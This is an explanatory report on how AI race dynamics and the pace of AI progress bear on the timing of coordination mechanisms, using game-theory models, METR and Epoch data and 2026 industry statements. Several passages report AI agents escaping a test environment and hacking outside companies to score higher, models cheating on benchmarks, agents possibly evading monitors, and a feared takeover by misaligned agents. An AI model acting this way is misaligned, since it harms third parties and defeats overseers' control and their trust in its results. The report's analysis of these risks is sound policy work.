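# Timing coordination on AI development against the pace of AI progress

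## Background: AI competition and the mechanisms proposed to limit its speed

A handful of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which Elon Musk heads. The White House has endorsed the competition because it does not want the United States to lose its lead over China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

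The *capability frontier* is the level of the most capable AI system that anyone has, released or not. Researchers have proposed limiting how fast the frontier moves for years, and in 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to say the same. A *coordination mechanism* is any arrangement by which competing developers or states limit or align their development, from a voluntary pledge to a treaty. Its timing matters as much as its content. A limit that takes effect after the dangerous stretch of development is too late to help, and one that starts years before anyone sees the danger may attract few members.

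### Why developers who prefer a slower pace may race anyway

In a simple model of AI competition, two developers, A and B, each choose between racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and holding back. AGI is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. The units are arbitrary, and only the order of the payoffs matters.

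| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives A more whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without either side being reckless or confused, since A can sincerely prefer a world in which both go slowly and still race. A bare promise from B to hold back does not help, because if A believes it, A expects to get 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back.

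Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute these payoffs. They cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not come to dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is then no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still never does worse than restraint. Both options pay 3 against a rival who holds back, while racing pays 1 and restraint pays 0 against a rival who races. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only if the lone racer's payoff falls below 3.

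This argument depends mostly on the risk of disaster, and other models show how high that risk must be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of many rounds in which players develop safely or unsafely. An unsafe player gets 2.4 points a round against a safe rival, where a safe player would get 1, and 2 points against an unsafe rival, where a safe player would get 0.6. Two unsafe players therefore do better each round than two safe ones, so without disasters there is no dilemma. Over a whole race, two players who are always unsafe collect 68 points for every 59 that two safe players collect. Mutual safety gives a higher expected score only if the chance of losing everything exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent, so a player who puts the risk at 5 percent has no reason to coordinate in this game.

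Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary the severity of a catastrophe instead of its probability. Two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant domain. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers, whose forecasts on such matters are very uncertain. If the states think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the value of winning, both race. If they think it would be ruinous enough, both pause without any agreement. Between these extremes, each state would pause if it could be sure that the other would, so the obstacle is trust. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other, seeing a chance to overtake, races.

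The mechanism needed depends on which of these situations developers are in. Reliable inspection may be enough if the obstacle is a lack of trust. If racing is the dominant strategy, inspection would only confirm that the rival is racing, so a mechanism has to change the payoffs.

### Four kinds of mechanism

Any mechanism has to set a limit, detect breaches and respond to them. The race game shows why these parts depend on one another. Suppose a regulator fines every racer 2.5 units. Racing alone then yields 1.5, compared with 3 for restraint, and racing against a racer yields −0.5, compared with 0. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the other developer does. If the regulator catches only half of all racers, however, the expected fine falls to 1.25. Racing alone then yields 2.75, still less than 3, but racing against a racer yields 0.75, which is better than restraint. The same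 fine now prevents racing only between developers who already trust each other to hold back.

Setting the limit is hard because someone has to choose what to measure. One option is pretraining loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns by trial and reward. A cap on pretraining would not have limited that gain, and would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, mention other options, such as capability thresholds or the share of computing power that goes into new systems. As of mid-September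 2026, the industry had not agreed on any of these measures.

Detecting violations requires *verification*, the technical and human means of checking that parties keep an agreement. The speed of verification matters as well as its accuracy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms and find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts.

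The quickest mechanism to adopt is **a firm's own commitment**, because the firm can set a limit, and later drop it, without anyone else's consent. Anthropic promised not to train any AI system without first guaranteeing that its safeguards would be adequate, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead, which is almost exactly the reasoning of the race game. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if its systems reach a risk level it calls "critical". After a serious security incident in July, several outside experts thought the company might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,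 and Meta*). Outsiders have little evidence for checking whether a firm has kept such a pledge when the firm itself judges whether the condition has been met.

Still, firms do sometimes act on such commitments. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that in November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. But one firm cannot slow the others. Anthropic wrote in June, as quoted by Dawn, that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" and would accomplish much less than a joint one.

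**An agreement among firms** removes some of that worry. The firms need a common standard and a way to check one another, perhaps through outside evaluators with access to internal models and logs. Enforcement is the weak point, because firms can expose a cheat or resume racing but have no authority to punish. They also cannot bind a developer that stays out, and antitrust law may limit what they can agree to. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains.

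**National law** can bind developers without their agreement and penalize violations. Several American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the laws' lead sponsors, describes recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a "warning shot". At the federal level, Leicht noted that month that President Trump had shown no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. National law also applies only within a country's borders. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceding that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

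**An international agreement** could in principle cover everyone at the frontier, but no authority above states can enforce it, so the parties have to punish a breach themselves, by imposing sanctions or resuming development at full speed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic says a meaningful slowdown requires several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each lab to be able to verify that the others have stopped. Nobody has met those conditions yet. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent", and Beijing dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing's position could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

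### Pacing, pausing and the two dates

*Pacing* means deliberately holding capability progress to a rate that safety work and institutions can match, without stopping it. A *pause* means stopping some defined part of AI development for a time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose a speed between zero and one, while safety advances at a fixed rate in between, say 0.4. If the leading firm races at full speed, the frontier moves 0.6 units further ahead of safety each period. If the firm paces at 0.4, the distance stays the same. If it pauses, safety gains 0.4 units on the frontier per period.

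Writers on the subject often confuse pacing with a pause. The headline of Nolan's June article described Anthropic as urging "a global pause on development", but the company had written that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" it, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Amodei has since distinguished the two more sharply. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause does have the practical advantage of being easier to verify, because an inspector has to establish only that a defined activity has stopped, whereas pacing requires somebody to measure a rate, which is difficult, as pretraining loss illustrates.

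A mechanism's *adoption date* is the day the parties agree to it, and its *effective date* is the later day when it begins to constrain what developers do. News reports usually give the adoption date, but a mechanism can alter the course of development only from its effective date. Even a simple measure by one company takes time to start. On September 12 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and the company had begun working with them by the time of the November essay. That measure lets evaluators check what the company does but does not limit its speed. A treaty on speed would need checking methods, inspectors and the consent of rival governments before it could constrain anyone.

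### How timing became a live question in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Roussel and colleagues report that more than 30,000 people signed it. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

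In 2026 the companies' own staff took up the subject because of *automated AI research*, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement* when each improved system helps build the next. On June 4 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and asked for an internationally coordinated option to slow down. Some observers suspected hype because the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for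 safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy has 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and by mid-September there were close to 1,400. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may therefore need the option to slow development to gain time, but that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They add that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of development across the whole frontier, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

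They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The premise that the tools are missing makes the statement an argument about timing. If the tools do not exist when a government sees the danger and decides to slow development, it cannot do so immediately, so somebody has to start building them earlier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that the labs should begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

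By September some AI leaders wanted more than the option to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On September 12 Amodei published the first of the two essays on pacing. According to Berkowitz's timeline, it appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and at about 11 Musk wrote "Dario is right." Musk had signed the 2023 letter but had since stayed out of the industry's joint calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct.

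It is unclear how much these endorsements commit anyone to. Musk's was three words long, and Hassabis added that the details "need working through". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the push for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI did say it would follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, but evaluators can't verify a limit until one is set.

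Amodei's essay argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. Amodei thinks they can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two would now be valuable. Amodei also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. On this account, a limit that starts late in 2027 might come too late.

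Three questions need answers whether or not Amodei has the dates right. How fast must progress be before competition becomes a *sprint*, in which each side goes as fast as it can and gives up safety work it would otherwise do, because the prize seems near? By what date must a limit be working to have any effect, and how long before that must someone decide to build it? How much *legitimacy* and *uptake* does a limit lose if it is adopted early? Legitimacy is how far those whom the limit binds or affects accept its right to bind them, and uptake is how many of the relevant parties join and how fully they comply.

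## What "pace" means and how fast AI is advancing

People who disagree about the pace of AI are often talking about different quantities. They may mean how capable the best systems are, how quickly those systems improve, whether the improvement is speeding up, how far the leader is ahead of its rivals, or how quickly capability grows compared with the work of making it safe. The table below uses invented figures for a leading developer that starts at 100 points on a capability scale and a follower that starts at 90. The safety score is the highest capability, on the same scale, that developers know how to control. It rises by 7 points in year 1, 4 in year 2 and 1 in year 3, because the developers keep moving staff from safety to products.

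| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level:** the leader's score at the end of the year | 110 | 118 | 124 |
| **Rate:** points the leader gained during the year | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| **Acceleration:** change in the rate from the year before | – | −2 | −2 |
| **Gap:** the leader's score minus the follower's | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| **Rate relative to safety work:** the leader's gain minus the gain in safety | 3 | 4 | 5 |

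The rate of AI progress is slowing, but the level of capability is still rising. The follower has almost caught up with the leader, and capability gets further ahead of safety every year.

The gap most directly affects whether a sprint occurs. At the end of year 1 the follower is nearly ten months behind the leader, so the leader can spend three months on safety tests and stay in front. By the end of year 3 the follower is only two months behind, and the same tests would lose the leader its position. A sprint also requires the prize to seem near, which depends on the level and the rate.

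A deadline depends on the level, rate and acceleration of AI progress. Suppose that systems become dangerous at 142 points, 18 above the leader's score in year 3. At a constant 6 points a year, the leader reaches 142 in three years. If the rate rises by 2 points each year, the leader gains 8 points and then 10, and reaches it in two. If the rate falls by 2 points each year, the leader gains 4 points and then 2, and stops at 130. Comparing the leader's rate with that of safety work shows how much a pacing rule would have to slow the leader. In year 3, the leader would have to gain 1 point instead of 6 for safety work to keep up.

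### Task length and benchmark scores

METR, a research nonprofit, measures capability by the length of the tasks that an AI agent can finish alone. Its researchers time people on a set of software tasks, have a model try the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50 percent *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That is roughly sevenfold growth a year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold. By comparison, Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

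METR's estimates of the time horizon itself are less precise than its estimates of how fast the horizon is growing. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 61 hours. At a success rate of 80 percent, the model's horizon is about 70 minutes, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that people can rely on the model to do 12 hours of work.

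The test can no longer measure the strongest models reliably, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more and some models cheat. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered none of these figures robust. At a doubling time of 129 days, the lowest and highest are more than a year and a half of progress apart. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November with new results for public models. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain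 weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

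The ECI and the time horizon both describe steady progress, although the ECI rises in a straight line and the horizon grows exponentially. When a horizon doubles from 12 hours to 24, it grows by 12 hours, and the next doubling adds 24. Progress therefore appears to accelerate when measured in hours, even if the doubling time stays the same. A more useful test of acceleration is whether the ECI starts gaining more points a year or the horizon starts doubling in fewer days.

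### Whether progress has accelerated

Several researchers have found such a break, but they date it differently. Epoch AI found one around the arrival of reasoning models in three of the four measures it examined. A single straight line best fits the fourth, which comes from a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to about the summer of 2026.

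OpenAI's pretraining record points to February 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives the record in log-perplexities and proposes that measure as a basis for shared safety standards. To compute log-perplexity, researchers take the probability that a model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over the text. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would score 0.69 with natural logarithms, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

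In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year at first and then by about 14 percent a year.

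A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls does not imply a sevenfold change in how fast capability grows. OpenAI's record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as with GPT-4o and o3, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and scores 27 points higher on the ECI. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's code sample is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement.

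Even if the break is real, it may be a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company applied a backlog of ordinary human research to computing power it already had, and the steep line should flatten once the backlog is gone. gw does not claim this is certain, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

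The loss record breaks its trend, but two capability indexes, the ECI and the MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, proposed since, that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss reflects how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, while capability test scores also depend on how well it reasons over thousands of fragments.

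The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations.

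nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024 and now includes comments on METR's study, offers a rival interpretation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's break may simply be the reasoning breakthrough arriving late.

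Epoch's public scores are roughly consistent with this. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second figure falls to 18 if the period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July instead. The scores don't show what caused the change. If a late breakthrough did, Anthropic's progress should continue along a new straight line, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper.

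### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's research Claude carries out. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, sorted them into categories, and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. It did none of the work fully autonomously, and a human supervises the work it leads. The estimate depends on one Claude model's rating of another's work.

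The share of the work that Claude does is different from how much it speeds up a project. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the remaining 74 percent at their old speed, a project would take 74 percent of the original time, making it 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would also have to make the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast, so that it takes 50 percent of the original time instead of 74. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's only if Claude also substantially speeds up the tasks that people still lead.

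That help has become difficult to test directly. METR used to compare software developers working with and without AI, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls that method unreliable because some developers now refuse to take part or withhold the tasks on which they expect AI to help most. As a result, the comparisons understate how much AI helps.

Agents working without people still contributed only modestly in the summer. In July METR (2026) had several models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimized. A 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and estimated that they matched human researchers only up to a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000, which implies gains of about 1 percent at best. The test did not cover people and agents working together, which is how Anthropic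 does most of its research.

### The gaps between developers

Epoch's dated scores also give a rough estimate of how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on the ECI. The first American model to score at least as high was GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, so the lag was a little over four months. Kimi K3's score has a 90 percent interval of 154.7 to 159.7, which widens the estimated lag to between three and seven months.

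Eight months earlier, another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, came out nearly seven months after the first American model to reach the same score. It scored 4.2 points below the best model at the time, compared with 5.2 points for Kimi K3. The gap in points grew even though the lag in months shrank, because the best American models were gaining points faster. For a sprint, the lag in months probably matters more, because it shows how long a leader could wait before a rival caught up.

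Release dates understate the gap because companies use their best models internally before they sell them. In a study of February and March 2026, which Metavert summarizes, METR put the 50 percent horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and that of companies' internal models at probably 16 hours or more. At METR's doubling time, the internal models are at least two months ahead. The 80 percent horizons, about 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones, imply a lead of four to six months. The American frontier is therefore more than four months ahead of the Chinese frontier, unless Chinese companies hold back models for as long as American ones do.

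Unreleased models also affect estimates of acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that one model made a leap while the general trend stayed the same. Only the scores of internal models rule out that conclusion, and rival companies and governments do not normally see those scores.

### Capability growth against safety work

Safety progress has no agreed unit, so nobody can subtract it from capability progress as the invented table does. Anthropic publishes some substitutes. According to IT之家, its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and a live monitor stopped about 0.002 percent of them. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. The number of blocked actions is hard to interpret because it could fall if agents behave better or if they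 have learned to avoid the monitor. The number of human reviews is more informative. If agents do twice as much work and people still review 50 conversations, human oversight per unit of work halves.

AI capabilities have visibly advanced faster than testing, which is one part of safety work. In January 2026 METR expanded its set of long tasks from 14 to 31, but in its progress report for the period to the end of February it already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

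Pachocki's proposal does not require a common unit. Companies would adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but, like Lorica, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

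### Forecasts of faster progress from automated research

Forecasts for the next few years depend mostly on whether the current speed-up will cause further speed-ups. Suppose AI has doubled the speed of progress, so that a gain of 14 ECI points takes six months instead of a year. If the speed then stays the same, the next 56 points take two years. If the speed doubles again after every 14 points, successive 14-point gains take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, so the 56 points take a little over eleven months. If that pattern continued indefinitely, any amount of further progress would take less than a year. If a shortage of computing power capped the speed at four times the rate before AI sped it up, the 56 points would take fifteen months.

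The shortest forecasts assume something like the compounding case. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

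AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years, a much wider range. It does not expect the winner to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote it, had expected AI to multiply the speed of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's estimate of 2 is well above that, although its range goes down to 1.3.

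The main disputed premise is that extra research labor can keep speeding up progress even if computing power grows no faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson finds strong new evidence for the first stage and a little for the third. The evidence for the first is that Anthropic's supply of research labor seems to have grown faster than the rise in capability would have suggested.

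The second stage is the weakest, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while its training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the view that extra labor is almost useless without extra compute, but it doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's speed. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not find them without larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, "could still go either way".

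Judgment may be another bottleneck. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and choosing a promising line of research is not one of those tasks. When METR asked models in its November tests to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. If that weakness persists, people will still set the direction of research and will limit its speed even when AI does most of the work. Davidson expects full automation to make progress much faster than today even if the acceleration is not self-sustaining.

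## When a near prize turns competition into a sprint

An AI company can speed up by adding resources, such as researchers and computing power, or by skipping work, such as a round of safety tests. In ordinary fast competition companies mostly add resources, but in a sprint they also skip safety work because the prize seems near.

Suppose a developer spends three months testing each new model. If its rival doubles its staff and the developer does the same, competition speeds up but the tests still happen. If the developer comes to believe that the rival is three months from AGI and cancels the tests, it is sprinting. A company that skips tests because it thinks its models are harmless is careless rather than sprinting, since it would skip them even if the prize were distant. Evidence of danger might change that company's mind, but it may not slow a sprinting company, which already knows the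 tests are worth doing.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 only partly fits this definition. It cited its competitors when it dropped its promise on safeguards, which fits a sprint, but it also delayed its next model in November, which a company in a full sprint would not have done.

Racing shortens the time left to work on alignment and diverts time and money from safety research, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). These two losses multiply. A company with 20 safety researchers and four years left gets 80 researcher-years of safety work. If a race halves both numbers, the company gets 20.

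### How a narrow lead erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the idea an early formal statement. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5. The winner has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

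How far teams cut safety depends partly on their enmity, e, which measures how much they mind a rival's success. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all n teams have the same safety level, x. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth ex, so the team gains εex/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra ε risk of disaster, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at x = μ/(en).

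When μ and the teams' enmity, e, both equal 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams settle at 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. If two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a team is fully safe only if it leads by 1 or more.

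Knowledge of capabilities can therefore make a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. Rivals could also learn how close the race is from public measurements, which a limit on development would probably need. Armstrong and colleagues do not conclude that secrecy is always better, since it hinders trust and agreements, and public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low.

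Their model does not include the passage of time. A single choice of safety level settles the race, so the model describes teams that are already sprinting and cannot show how near the prize must be before they start.

### The distance to the prize

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, add the distance to the prize. Two teams advance step by step towards supremacy in some field of AI. At every step they share income from their existing products, and the first to finish takes a large prize. The values below come from the paper's examples.

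| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Steps a safe team needs to reach the prize | 100 or 1,000,000 |
| B | Value of the prize | 10,000 |
| b | Market income that the teams share at each step | 4 |
| c | Cost of safety work at each step | 1 |
| s | Speed of an unsafe team, if a safe team's speed is 1 | 1.5 |
| p_r | Probability that a team that is always unsafe has a disaster and loses all it has earned | 0.6 |
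| p_fo | Probability, at each step, that others find out an unsafe team, which then gets no market income for that step | 0.5 |

A team's strategy can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying what its rival did at the previous step.

Two safe teams split a market income of 4 and pay 1 each for safety, so each keeps 1. When a safe team meets an unsafe one, they split the income in proportion to their speeds, with 1.6 going to the safe team and 2.4 to the unsafe one. Half the time, however, the unsafe team is found out and the safe team takes all 4. After paying for safety, the safe team averages 1.8 and the unsafe team 1.2. Two unsafe teams average 1.5 each.

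The prize adds much more than this when W is 100. Spread over the 100 steps a safe team needs, the prize of 10,000 is worth 100 a step. Two safe teams finish together and get 50 a step each. An unsafe team beats a safe one, takes the whole prize and needs two thirds as many steps, so it gets 150 a step. Two unsafe teams get 75 a step each. When W is 1,000,000, the whole prize is worth only 0.01 a step. The table below adds the market income to the prize and multiplies an unsafe team's total by 0.4, its chance of avoiding disaster.

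| A team's average payoff per step | 100 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against a safe rival | 51 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 60.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe against an unsafe rival | 30.6 | 0.6 |

With 100 steps to go, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two unsafe teams get 30.6 each but would get 51 each if both were safe. With a million steps to go, a team does better by being safe, whatever its rival does. The danger, the monitoring and the speed advantage are the same in both cases, so the shorter distance to the prize is all that makes teams give up safety for speed.

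Han and colleagues call the race "early" when B/W is far above b, because the prize comes early, and "late" when B/W is far below b. At the values in the table, safe development is the better choice against any rival when the race takes more than about 2,500 steps, and unsafe development is better when it takes fewer than about 1,900. Between those lengths, each team does best by doing what its rival does.

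### Where regulation helps

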